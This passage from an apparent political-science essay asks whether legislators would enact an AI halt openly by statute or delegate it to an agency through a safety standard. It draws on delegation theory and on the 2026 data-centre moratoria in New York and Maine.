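His opponent Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, described this as a licensing regime. He said regulators rarely ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation authorities, for example, check a plane's parts and its makers' procedures against technical standards, and do not demand proof that it will never crash. Tegmark answered that companies could instead show that the calculated risk was low enough, as he said builders of nuclear reactors must. Ball also predicted that professions and businesses threatened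 by AI would use the regulator to block it, perhaps by demanding that a model not eliminate jobs.

If Ball is right about those professions, they would be organised supporters who remember who voted for the standard, which would raise both B and b. But he needed only one sentence to describe a safety standard as a licensing regime, and a rival candidate could do the same in an advertisement.

A reader's comment on *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* makes the political claim more directly. The commenter thinks that mandatory safety standards could be enacted in time, that support for a hard pause is far from mature, and that tightening the standards is probably the best way to stop AI. The essay takes the opposite view, but about verification. It explicitly sets politics aside and argues that the United States and China could verify a complete stop more easily than a set of permitted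 uses, because they would not have to agree on which computations to allow or which tests to trust. Both could be right, since Bill B is easier to pass because it leaves the argument over tests until after the vote, but that also makes it harder to administer.

Leicht explains why supporting an open pause might be unusually risky for a politician. For moderates who want to regulate AI, condemning a pause is the easiest way to show that they aren't hostile to technology. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a data-centre moratorium in 2026, moderate Democrats called it "idiocy" and "China First" within hours. A member who supports a pause risks looking like a radical before anyone has lost a job. Leicht does not recommend Bill B instead. He wants transparency rules first, then independent assessment, and only later narrow requirements that fix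 the problems the assessors find.

His caution fits what states have passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study, reports that the most demanding state proposals won little support, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* adds that the California and New York laws give nobody the power to block a release. Standards may therefore pass more easily only when companies can already meet them. If so, a strict Bill B would fall in Case 3, although blame is only one of many reasons bills fail.

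An unsuccessful pause could also hurt a later standard. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, whose author wants to stop the development of superintelligence, warns that opponents will cite the moratorium as evidence that AI regulation is left-wing populism in disguise. If so, every legislator who later voted for the standard would share some of the blame for the pause.

Leicht was too pessimistic about pauses on new data centres. By August, data centres had become very unpopular with voters, and candidates for governor and the Senate from both parties were backing pauses on new ones. That looks like Case 2, though a halt to AI itself does not yet. Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's call to stop building machines that humans cannot control. None embraced it, almost none criticised it, and about half did not reply. Silence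 makes sense for politicians who can't tell whether a halt will be popular.

### A rival's lead and a later catastrophe

Opponents of a pause often say that another country would overtake the one that stopped. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* claims that a data-centre moratorium "would ensure that someone else wins". Ball raised the same objection to Tegmark's licensing regime, so a standard would face it too.

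The loss could also come quickly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites estimates from the AI Futures Project that put the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader's frontier stopped advancing, the rival would need about a year to catch up. On those figures, a rival could catch up well before Bill A's three years were over, and every member of the House would face an election during those three years.

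Under Bill A, challengers could point to a member's vote for the ban, whereas under Bill B members could defend themselves by asking why the agency had not relaxed its rule. That defence is limited because Congress could overrule the agency.

So far, the legislator has lost no votes by opposing both bills, but if an AI system later caused a disaster, voters might look up who had refused to act. Suppose she puts the chance of a disaster at 5% and expects to lose 100,000 votes if it happens. Opposing both bills would then lose her 5,000 votes on average. If either bill would spare her that loss, then in Case 3 fear of blame should lead her to vote for the open pause, because she would lose 4,000 votes by backing it and 4,800 by backing the standard.

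If the agency had approved the model that caused the disaster, much of the blame would fall on its officials, and they would know this in advance. The victims of a bad approval are easy to find, while people who would have benefited from a rejected model may never learn what they missed. Officials would therefore have a reason to refuse doubtful applications, which makes a de facto halt more likely than the wording of Bill B suggests. Presidential appointees who favoured the industry could push for approval instead.

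### What uncertainty adds

In practice, legislators would not know how strictly the agency would read "safe", which could make Bill B much easier to pass. Suppose the legislator in Case 3 gets credit for passing a safety law whatever the agency does, but gets blamed only if development stops. If she puts the chance of a halt at 40%, she would gain 4,200 votes and lose 3,600 on average, so she would support the bill. She would oppose it if she put the chance above about 47%. Because her support depends on a good chance that Bill B will not halt anything, the bill's easier passage is not evidence that a halt has become easier to enact.

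Members with opposite aims could also support the bill because they expect different things from it, as members did with the railway act of 1887. Vermeule (2006) notes in *The Delegation Lottery* that both sides of a dispute may gamble on a vague law, often on who will interpret it as well as on what it will mean. Bill B names the agency, but a court could still decide how much the word "safe" permits.

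Vermeule was criticising the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson's model of delegation, which assumes that legislators dislike risk. He found it puzzling that risk-averse legislators would enter a lottery at all. The same doubt applies to AI, where the possible outcomes are far apart. An industry-friendly member might rate a lenient standard at +2, because it would reassure customers, and a halt at −10. She would vote for Bill B only if she thought the chance of a halt was below one in six.

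Published evidence makes such optimism harder to justify. An industry lobbyist can use METR's review of Anthropic's report to show a legislator what a strict reading of a standard would do. The lobbyist can also read the public statements of advocates who recommend standards as a way to stop AI.

A bill that just says "safe" has one advantage over a long list of demands, because each group can imagine that its own concern is covered. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* criticises Sanders's bill for combining safety with labour and utility costs, arguing that this makes progress on any of them less likely. The vagueness can also last. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A similar delay under Bill B could carry legislators past an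 election, but the halt would not have started by then.

### When the prediction holds, reverses or fails

If everyone expects the standard to stop AI, the prediction can be stated exactly. The pause gains a legislator votes when B/C is above 1, and the standard does so when B/C is above k/b. Only the standard can pass when

k/b < B/C < 1.

With the shares in Case 1, k/b is about 0.57, so the standard passes and the pause fails only when the credit for a halt is worth between 57% and 100% of the blame. Below that range, neither bill passes. Above it, both do, though legislators prefer the standard until the credit is twice the blame, and the pause after that. The prediction therefore applies to a halt that is moderately unpopular.

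The prediction reverses when a legislator who delegates keeps a larger share of the blame than of the credit. With the shares in Case 3, a halt that brings 11,000 votes in credit and costs 10,000 in blame gains her 1,000 votes as an open pause but loses her 1,300 as a standard. She could keep more of the blame if companies remembered her vote while the voters who wanted a halt thanked the agency or never noticed that the halt had begun.

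The prediction can also fail if the president vetoes Bill B. Blame that Congress shifts to an agency may fall on the president who appoints its head, as criticism of the Fable order fell on the administration. A president who expected to be blamed for every refusal under the bill might veto it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. Giving the decision to a more independent agency would reduce that risk for the president, but would also make it harder for the president to control how strict the agency is.

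## The case that legislators delegate for expertise, agreement or commitment

A legislator with nothing to fear from voters could still prefer Bill B. She might not know what evidence would show an AI model to be safe. She might have a firm opinion that too few colleagues share, or she might expect the next Congress to abandon whatever this one decides. Political scientists have built a theory of delegation on each of these problems, and each theory is relevant to AI.

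### What an informed agency is worth

Legislatures have too little time and technical knowledge to write all the rules a modern state uses. In 2013, according to de Figueiredo and Stiglitz's *Democratic Rulemaking* (2015), US agencies finalised more than 2,800 rules while Congress passed 72 public laws. Fiorina thought this explanation of delegation too easy. In *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (1999), Epstein and O'Halloran treat limited time and knowledge as transaction costs that legislators weigh against others. They compare Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Congress can make policy in its own committees, which uses up members' time and invites them to trade favours, as they did in writing the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930. Or it can delegate and risk an agency pursuing its own aims. On this theory, Congress delegates a policy when making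 it in committee would have a higher political cost than leaving it to an agency.

A small model with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Outcomes lie on a line where 0 is the level of caution Congress wants from AI developers, with stricter outcomes below 0 and laxer ones above. Congress can write a safety test into the statute, but its members don't know how demanding the test will be in practice. The outcome is p + w, where p is the rule and w is a surprise, equally likely to be +4 or −4. Congress's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and 0, so a large miss is much worse than a small one. If Congress writes the rule p = 0 itself, it loses 16 whether w is +4 or −4.

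An agency can study the problem and learn w before choosing p. It then sets the rule so that the outcome is a, the agency's preferred point. Congress avoids the risk of choosing p without knowing w, but it gets a instead of 0 and loses a². Congress therefore does better by delegating when a is within 4 points of 0.

Congress can do better by limiting the agency's choice. The last column below shows Congress's average loss if the statute lets the agency pick only rules between −4 and +4.

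| Agency's aim (a) | Congress writes the rule | Agency chooses freely | Agency chooses within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 64 | 32 |

If w is +4, the agency that aims at 5 sets the rule at 1 and gets the outcome it wants, which is a loss of 25 for Congress. If w is −4, the agency would prefer a rule of 9 but cannot go above 4, so the outcome is 0. The average loss is 12.5, so Congress gains from delegating to this agency, though it would not give it unlimited discretion. With an agency that aims at 8, Congress does best to write the rule itself.

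Epstein and O'Halloran give the example of farm price supports, where such limits might let officials set the support anywhere between 60 and 90 per cent of a benchmark price. Congress needs to set limits in advance because it may be unable to correct the agency afterwards. Suppose the House wants an outcome of 0, the Senate wants 1 and the president wants 5. An agency can move policy to 5, which political scientists call bureaucratic drift, and the president will veto any bill that moves it back.

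Applied to AI, the model favours Bill B only if the agency can learn w. If the agency knows no more than Congress, it adds its own bias to the original uncertainty, and Congress loses 16 + a². METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods make this a serious possibility. But the agency could learn later and revise its rule without a new statute, whereas Bill A's limit would stay fixed for three years. Legislators who want expertise should therefore choose Bill B if they expect the science to improve and trust the agency's aims. Otherwise the theory gives them little reason to delegate.

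Bill A is also an unusual kind of statute. *Statutory Delegations and Detailed Instructions* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Pacific Legal Foundation, argues that Congress can write detailed laws and often has. But it concedes that Congress almost never sets limits that depend on technical fact-finding, such as the permitted concentration of lead in drinking water. Counting computing operations is easy, but somebody has to work out why the limit should be 10²⁷ rather than a tenth of that.

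### Discretion in 257 postwar laws

To test their theory, Epstein and O'Halloran started with the political scientist David Mayhew's list of important laws passed between 1947 and 1990. They added laws from the next Congress and dropped treaties, constitutional amendments and laws with thin summaries, leaving 257. For each law, they calculated the share of major provisions that delegated authority to the executive branch. To get a score for discretion, they then reduced that share according to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained, such as time limits, public hearings and reporting duties. For example, if 12 of a law's 40 major provisions delegate authority, the share is 30%. If the law also contains 7 of the 14 constraints, they halve the share to get a discretion score of 15%.

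The average discretion score was 18%. Nine laws scored above 50%, and 25 delegated nothing. Discretion was about 4 percentage points lower when the president's party did not control both chambers of Congress, a sizeable difference given the average. It was higher in laws from committees that handled more complex subjects. It was also higher when a committee's views were far from those of the wider party, perhaps because members trusted the executive more than their unrepresentative colleagues.

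The result on divided government fits poorly with the blame-shifting account. If members had mainly wanted somebody to blame, they should have delegated more to presidents from the other party, who make excellent scapegoats. Instead, members delegated less to them, as one would expect if they cared what the agency would do. Blame shifting may still have been a second motive that made this reduction smaller.

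The evidence on complexity is weaker. Epstein and O'Halloran measured it mainly by how many hearings a committee held, assuming that members hold hearings to gather information. But they also quote a description of hearings as a way for members to learn which groups support or oppose a bill. A committee may therefore hold many hearings because its subject is contentious, and the blame-shifting theory also predicts more delegation on contentious subjects. They tried a third measure, the breadth of a committee's responsibilities, and got a similar result. This objection applies less to that measure, but broad responsibilities are only a rough sign of technical difficulty.

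They also cite the 25 laws that delegated nothing, many of which dealt with taxes, Social Security or the minimum wage. If Congress delegated solely to avoid difficult choices, they argue, it would not have settled such contentious matters itself. But several of those laws raised benefits or cut taxes, and a legislator who fears blame has no reason to hide her part in either. The Revenue and Expenditure Control Act of 1968, which put a surcharge on income tax, is stronger evidence for their argument. So is the law that banned cigarette advertising on television, which resembles Bill A. In that law, Congress named a forbidden activity and left the executive no discretion, although a well-organised industry stood to lose.

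Blame also plays a part in Epstein and O'Halloran's own explanation. They note that the laws that delegated the most discretion often concerned defence, health or the environment, where bad policy can be disastrous and good policy wins little credit. Their clearest example is airline safety, where politicians get no thanks for preventing crashes but face intense scrutiny after one. Delegating is fairly safe here because Congress and the president want much the same thing and failures are easy to detect. AI safety is just as unrewarding for politicians, but Congress and the president may want different things, and an agency's mistakes could go unnoticed for years.

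The staff who write bills describe a similar division of labour. For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) interviewed 137 congressional staff members in 2011 and 2012, split about evenly by party and chamber. Almost all said that drafters mean agencies to fill gaps about the details of implementation (99%) or the agency's area of expertise (93%). Only 28% said the same of major policy questions, and 33% of questions of major political significance. One said that elected officials keep the major questions "to themselves", and some volunteered that controversy makes them write more precisely.

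If that is right, Congress should be reluctant to leave a halt to an agency, because stopping a large industry is a major question by any definition. But staff members have reason to make their work look responsible, and they may not know why their employers voted as they did. A few also admitted that drafters sometimes have to leave a hard question unresolved when members cannot agree.

### A bill that a majority can sign

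Delegation can also be a compromise that holds a coalition together. Imagine a chamber of 100 members, of whom 60 want developers to prove their models safe. Of those 60, 35 will support only a test that a careful developer could pass today, and the other 25 only a test that no developer could pass today. A bill that spelled out either test would fail. A bill that requires models to be "safe" and leaves the test to an agency can win all 60 votes, if each group would rather have what it expects from the agency than no law.

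This explanation requires only that members prefer an uncertain result to another year of negotiation or no bill at all, whereas the lottery account requires them to like taking risks. Members might be willing to defend their preferred tests in public, but they delegate because those tests would split the coalition.

According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, when Gluck and Bressman asked drafters why statutes are ambiguous, 99% named the need for consensus, 93% the complexity of the issue, 92% a lack of time and 91% a wish to delegate. Since nearly all of them accepted each reason, the answers show that the need for consensus is a common cause of ambiguity, but not that it matters most.

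McCubbins (1983), in *Rational Individual Behavior and Collective Irrationality*, assumed that legislators want re-election and good policy, and that interest groups reward them with campaign resources. In his model, Congress tends to choose the method of regulation itself when the regulated groups agree on one, and is more likely to let an agency choose when they disagree. He tested the model on case studies that included the Toxic Substances Control Act and the Consumer Product Safety Act. Twight later cited the same two laws as evidence of blame avoidance, so researchers can explain the same law by competing motives.

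For AI, the agreement theory predicts Bill B when enough members want some form of safety requirement but disagree about its strictness, and Bill A when a majority already wants a stop. If McCubbins is right, disagreement among AI companies would also make Bill B more likely. The theory also gives advocates of a halt a reason for caution, because a coalition that needs vague wording to survive contains members who do not want a halt, and they will still be in Congress when the agency writes its rule.

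### Tying the next Congress's hands

Central banks are the classic case of delegation as commitment. A government may sincerely promise low inflation, but once employers and workers have set wages based on that promise, it is tempted to allow a burst of inflation. People who foresee this won't believe the promise. An independent bank that the government can't easily overrule makes it credible. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz extend the argument to industries such as railways and communications, where investors fear that politicians will force prices down once the expensive network is built. They also describe a more partisan version, in which a majority that expects to lose an election hands its policy to an insulated agency so that the winners can't easily reverse it.

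A Congress that halted AI development could expect similar temptations to relax the halt. A rival country might catch up, or a developer might promise a valuable medicine if it could train one more model. Legislators who wanted the halt to last might give an agency the power to refuse to relax it, but this works only if the agency's officials can say no to a president without losing their jobs.

Congress can no longer protect the leaders of most US agencies from being dismissed by the president without cause. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* recounts that President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed him to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this protection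 was unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the decision explicitly overruled a 1935 precedent on which Congress had relied. In a separate case, the court upheld the same kind of protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, by five votes to four. According to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the country's founders thought monetary policy should be free from political interference.

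The textbook example of commitment therefore still holds, but an AI regulator would probably be treated differently. Under Bill B, a president who wanted development to resume could replace officials who kept refusing applications with ones who would approve them. Courts could review the approvals, but the halt might be over before they ruled.

The commitment argument now favours a precise statute. Epstein and O'Halloran quote the political scientist Terry Moe's observation that legislators can protect a policy from future officeholders by specifying in "excruciating detail" what the agency must do. He thought this made agencies ineffective, but it leaves successors little to change without passing a new law. Bill A has that advantage against a hostile president, but it would lapse after three years if Congress forgot to renew it. If legislators were mainly worried about their successors,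 they would remove the expiry date.

### Keeping hold of the agency

The blame-shifting account assumes that a legislator who delegates a decision distances herself from it to some degree. Scholars around McCubbins argued in the 1980s that this distance is smaller than it looks. He and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways of watching an agency. In what they called police patrols, members look for problems themselves by holding hearings and demanding documents, which takes a lot of time. With fire alarms, members wait for affected groups to complain. An agency that knows a complaint will bring trouble may behave well enough that no one complains.

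McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast added that Congress can steer an agency before it decides. It can specify whom the agency must consult, what evidence it must consider and who can appeal. Through these procedures, members learn early of an unwelcome decision and favoured groups get a way to resist it. Agencies must also return to Congress for money and, in many cases, renewed authority.

The 257 laws are consistent with this. About 79% imposed rulemaking procedures beyond the usual ones, 55% required reports and half set a time limit on some delegated power. Epstein and O'Halloran found that the share of provisions that delegated stayed fairly constant after the war while the constraints multiplied, so total discretion fell. A Congress that only wanted to avoid hard decisions would have had little reason to add these constraints.

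It is harder to show that the controls work. If Congress never punishes an agency, the agency may be obeying perfectly or Congress may have lost interest, and Weingast and Mark Moran pointed out that the record looks the same either way. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz report a survey in which agency officials rated the influence of congressional committees and the White House over their decisions, on a scale from −4 for complete control by committees to +4 for complete control by the White House. The average answer was between 0 and 1, so officials, at least, think Congress still has a good deal of influence.

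Under Bill B, the developers would be the natural fire alarm, because they would complain as soon as the agency refused an application. People worried about a careless approval would usually be less organised and might never see the evidence. The agency would therefore find it hard to maintain a strict reading of "safe" unless Congress gave outside safety experts a formal right to object.

Legislators who can foresee an agency's decision and stop it share responsibility for it, but voters who never hear about the oversight may still blame only the agency. McCubbins and his colleagues weaken the claim that legislators lose control of a decision when they delegate it, but leave open whether they escape blame for it.

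### Telling the motives apart

Delegation by itself is almost useless as evidence of why legislators delegate. Clouser McCann and Shipan (2021), in *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*, searched significant laws from 1947 to 2016 and found that more than 99% delegate at least to some extent. Their method counts delegation far more generously than Epstein and O'Halloran's scores do. Even Bill A would count if it needed an agency to inspect computers, as it probably would. If Congress passed Bill B, every theory could explain it, because AI is technically difficult, its regulation divides potential allies, and a halt would create losers.

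De Figueiredo and Stiglitz cite theoretical work by Jordan and Fox in which voters cannot tell whether a legislator delegated to use an agency's expertise or for a worse reason. Because legislators often delegate for good reasons, those who do it for bad reasons escape punishment. If so, blame shifting should be most attractive on subjects where expertise is a believable excuse for delegating, and few subjects fit that description better than AI safety.

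The table lists four observations that could separate the motives, with what each motive would lead one to expect.

| Observation | Blame shifting | Expertise | Agreement | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agency gets a simple but unpopular decision | Likely | Unlikely | Likely only if supporters disagree on details | Likely only if successors would be tempted to reverse it |
| The other party holds the presidency | More discretion | Less discretion | No clear change | Less, unless the agency is insulated |
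| A law's authors attack the agency for applying its plain terms | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely, since plain terms leave nothing to dispute | Unlikely |
| A member is about to retire | Less interest in delegating | No change | No change | No change, or more interest |

Even the first row is not always conclusive, as military base closings show. Closing bases looks like a simple, unpopular decision, and Weaver counted it as a success for buck-passing. But Epstein and O'Halloran list base closings among the matters Congress delegates because it handles them inefficiently. Members might all agree that the country has too many bases, yet trade votes until every base survives. A commission solves that problem whether or not anyone fears blame. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing whether members would still have wanted a commission if they could have closed the bases by secret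 ballot.

Legislators' attacks on an agency are also only sometimes evidence of why they delegated. A member who complains that officials ignored the statute may be exercising the oversight that McCubbins described. If Congress told an agency to refuse any model whose developer could not rule out catastrophe, and the bill's sponsors then denounced it for refusing one, oversight would be a poor explanation for their attack. But the sponsors might have changed their minds after seeing the economic damage, so researchers would also want evidence from before the vote, such as a sponsor privately telling colleagues that the agency would take the criticism.

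An amendment requiring Congress to approve the agency's rule before it takes effect would also help show why members delegated. Members who wanted expertise should see some merit in it, because they would keep the agency's knowledge and could block a rule that strayed from what they intended. It should be unwelcome to members trying to avoid blame, because it brings the decision back to a recorded vote. Only 12% of the laws in Epstein and O'Halloran's sample required congressional approval of an agency's decisions. That fits blame shifting, but it also fits a Congress that delegated to save time and did not want to debate every rule twice.

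A cleaner test for AI would be a bill that copied Bill A's fixed limit but left an agency to declare when the ban began. Its supporters would already have agreed on the limit, and making the declaration would take little science. The bill also wouldn't bind a later president who could dismiss the agency's head. Blame shifting would then be a leading explanation for the delegation, unless members had another reason to leave the date open, such as bargaining with China over a joint halt.

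## The case that a popular pause is voted for openly

A legislator who expects voters to welcome a halt has little reason to let an agency announce it. David Mayhew gave the classic account of these incentives in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974). He assumed that members of Congress care only about re-election, and concluded that they would advertise (make their names familiar without saying anything controversial), claim credit for welcome results, and take positions in speeches and recorded votes.

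Members of Congress struggle to claim credit for a large national law, because voters have little reason to think that one member out of 535 made the difference. Mayhew therefore expected members to claim credit mostly for small things they could plausibly have arranged, such as a local bridge or a constituent's missing benefit payment. On bigger questions, most members do better by taking a position, since voters can reward them for being on the right side even if the bill fails, or passes and achieves nothing. The main exceptions are the few members who can show that they wrote the bill or pushed it through.

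Delegation weakens both kinds of appeal. If an agency stops AI development, its officials make the announcement, and a member who voted only for "safe" models has a weaker claim to the result. Her position is also less clear, because members with opposite aims could have voted for the same words. With the shares used earlier, an open vote benefits legislators more than delegation does once the credit is more than twice the blame. If a restriction is that popular, legislators can be expected to write it into the statute, vote on it by name and compete for credit for proposing it.

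In 2026 several legislatures had a chance to vote openly for a pause, in the form of moratoria on new data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models.

### New York's Legislature votes for a pause

By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's electricity grid, according to law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). More than 8 gigawatts of that joined the queue in 2025. Residents worried about electricity bills, water and noise.

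The Legislature acted in the last week of its session. Members introduced a bill late on Monday 1 June, and Speaker Carl Heastie told reporters the next day that the Assembly intended to pass it. King (2026), in *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers*, reported that advocates had wanted a three-year ban and that Heastie called the one-year version a compromise. On Thursday 4 June the Assembly passed the bill 102 to 39 and the Senate passed it 44 to 16. Newsday described the votes as largely along party lines. Construction unions, often allies of the Democrats who run both chambers, had tried at the last minute to block the bill.

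For one year, the bill would stop the state's environmental agency from issuing permits for new data centres with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. By one senator's figures, that is about what a town of 23,000 people uses. The bill would exempt existing data centres, changes to existing permits and projects already under construction.

The pause has much the same form as Bill A. It has a number, a prohibition and an expiry date, and no official has to decide whether a data centre is harmful. The rest of the bill delegates a good deal. The environmental agency must study the industry's effects and recommend rules, and utilities must create a separate class of customer so that data centres pay for the power lines and substations they need. Legislators made the simple, popular decision themselves and left the complicated ones to specialists. A wish to claim credit would explain this split,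 but so would a wish for expertise, since choosing a one-year pause takes much less knowledge than deciding who should pay for a substation.

Members' behaviour around the vote is better evidence of their motives. The New York State Senate's *The Stenographic Record* (2026) shows six supporters explaining their votes during the roll call. Senator Jeremy Zellner described how hundreds of residents had packed a meeting the day before about a data centre proposed for the Town of Tonawanda. BTPM's *Lawmakers urge Hochul to sign one-year data center moratorium* (2026) reports that he stood beside a road the day after the vote to urge the governor to sign the bill. Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the bill in the Senate, called its passage a "historic moment for New York" in a press release whose title credits her with passing it, New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes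 Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

Assemblymember Anna Kelles devoted a newsletter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), to the bill and called the pause "my data center moratorium". The bill combined language from five earlier ones, so she listed them by number, explained that three were hers, and named the two colleagues who had sponsored the others. This is a practical answer to Mayhew's problem, because with 146 supporters across the two chambers, a member who wants personal credit has to show which part of the law she wrote.

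Legislators trying to hide their role would hardly have behaved like this. But the debate also suggests that the pause was less safe politically than its supporters' enthusiasm made it seem. Senator Fahy insisted that "a moratorium is not a ban", though for a year it would have much the same effect on a developer without a permit. She may only have been answering opponents who called it a ban, but politicians don't usually avoid that word when they are certain voters want one.

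The votes also don't fit easily with a simple account in which members follow local demand, since party seems to have mattered at least as much as geography. Senator Rivera told opponents that the data centres would not come to the Bronx or Queens but to their own, emptier districts. If he was right, many of the members with the most to gain from a pause voted against it. They could take other positions, such as protecting jobs and letting towns decide. Assemblymember Paul Bologna, a Republican from the Buffalo area, said other states were "actively recruiting" the development that New York was running away from.

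Voting yes also carried little political risk, because nobody knew whether the pause would take effect. During the debate Senator Walczyk asked Gonzalez whether Governor Kathy Hochul would veto the bill, and Gonzalez replied that this was a question for the governor. A member could vote for the pause, tell constituents about it and never have to answer for a cancelled project if Hochul refused to sign. The size of the majority is therefore good evidence that members thought the pause was popular, but weaker evidence that they were ready to accept its consequences.

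### Hochul imposes her own

Hochul had said that municipalities should decide, and she was up for re-election in November. In late May she said she was looking at a moratorium "intensely", though not necessarily as a statewide approach, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction*. On 14 July, without signing the Legislature's bill, she issued Executive Order 62, which made New York the first state with a statewide pause on large new data centres.

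The order is narrower than the bill in most respects. The table compares the order with the Legislature's version and with a similar bill in Maine.

| | New York bill | Hochul's order | Maine bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of data centre | 20 megawatts or more | 50 megawatts or more | 20 megawatts or more |
| What stops | State environmental permits for new sites | Certain state environmental permits for building or expanding | State and municipal permits |
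| Who escapes | Existing sites and projects under construction | Applicants whose paperwork the agency had already judged complete | No exemption for the project in Jay |
| When it ends | After one year | When a state agency finishes its impact study and findings, within a year | 1 November 2027 |
| What happened | Passed 4 June; still on its way to the governor on 2 December | Signed 14 July | Vetoed 24 April |

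Both New York measures also exempt facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The order does not affect permits from local governments. Unlike the bill, it does not exempt projects that have begun construction, so it could apply to a developer whom the bill would have exempted.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* reports that a member of Hochul's staff called the bill "complicated" and said an order was the fastest way to act while they worked through it with the Legislature. This explanation is believable, because the bill covers electricity rates, water charges, labour standards and renewable energy, and Gonzalez had told the Senate that New York governors normally negotiate changes after a bill has passed.

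The order also had political advantages. If Hochul had signed the bill, she would have shared the credit with Gonzalez, Barrett, Kelles and others who had worked on it. By acting alone, she became the governor who imposed the country's first statewide pause, and she could set the limit at 50 megawatts instead of 20. Eric Wood of the New York Public Interest Research Group said in Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* that her version looked like a halfway point between the technology industry and her constituents. The credit-claiming account fits her decision to announce a pause herself, though she may have made it narrower to limit opposition.

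Hochul's pause is also less like Bill A than its announcement suggests. The environmental agency holds back applications until the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, submits its findings and a final study of data centres' environmental effects. She said this would take up to a year. New York's earlier halt to fracking also rested on an agency's finding. Hochul openly took responsibility for starting the pause but left its end partly to officials. She can cite their study if they finish early and the projects resume, or their unfinished work if the pause drags on.

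The Legislature's fixed one-year pause has the opposite weakness. According to Newsday, the bill gives the environmental agency 18 months to report on possible regulations. The pause would therefore lapse about six months before legislators received the report they were waiting for, unless they voted to extend it. One opponent raised this mismatch in the Senate. A legislature that wants credit for a short, moderate pause can choose a length because it sounds moderate and leave its successors to deal with the gap.

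Legislators kept pressing for their own bill. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026) reported that Gonzalez spoke at a rally about it on 2 December, a month after the election. In June, Bloomberg Government's *New York Moving One-Year Pause on Data Centers* (2026) had described the state's lawmakers as "election-wary", and Gonzalez had answered such suspicions by saying the election was not her only motive. Her persistence supports that claim at least a little, because a senator who cared only about the election could have taken Hochul's order as a victory and moved on.

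### The project in Jay

Maine's Legislature passed a moratorium on data centres two months before New York's. The House gave final approval on 8 April and the Senate on 14 April. Most Democrats voted for it and most Republicans against, with some bipartisan support in the House, according to Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026). The bill also set up a council to study where data centres should go and how to protect electricity customers.

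The dispute was over one project, a $550 million data centre that developers wanted to build in the town of Jay, on the site of a paper mill that had closed in 2023. The mill had accounted for about 22% of the town's tax base. Legislators voted down an amendment to exempt the project, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April.

Unusually, Mills endorsed the policy in the letter vetoing it (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). She wrote that "a moratorium is appropriate" given what large data centres had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states. She would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay, where she expected more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The same day, she signed a law that excludes data centres from the state's business tax incentives (Office of the Governor of Maine, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*).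 She later created a version of the study council by executive order.

Melanie Sachs, the bill's sponsor, disputed much of this. She told the House that some of the permits Mills cited belonged to an earlier project, and that nobody had given her committee evidence that the data centre would use little water or energy. Her father had worked at the mill. *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto* (Budion, 2026) reports that the House then voted 72 to 65, well short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto. *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills’ veto of data center ban* (Kail) reports that the attempt also failed in the Senate.

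Credit claiming explains the Legislature's votes better than it explains the governor's veto. Mills was running in a Democratic primary for the US Senate, and Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that Democratic legislators had supported the bill almost unanimously. A candidate seeking her party's approval would probably have signed it. She may have believed what she wrote about Jay. She may also have worried about a loss that voters could easily trace to her. If she had signed, the people of Jay would have known which jobs had disappeared and who was responsible, while other residents would never have seen the higher electricity bill that the moratorium had spared them.

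Legislators had less to fear from Jay than the executive did, because each cast one vote among many and few represented the town. This matters for Bill A, which also needs the signature of a single, very visible executive. A pause can be popular enough to pass both chambers and still fail because the executive would take more of the blame for the most obvious harm it causes.

Critics also accused Mills of avoiding responsibility. One said that the veto was "passing the buck to the next Governor", according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026), and Seth Berry of the advocacy group Our Power called Jay a pretext. Mills had refused the ban openly, so these complaints show how readily people accuse politicians of avoiding blame when they dislike a decision.

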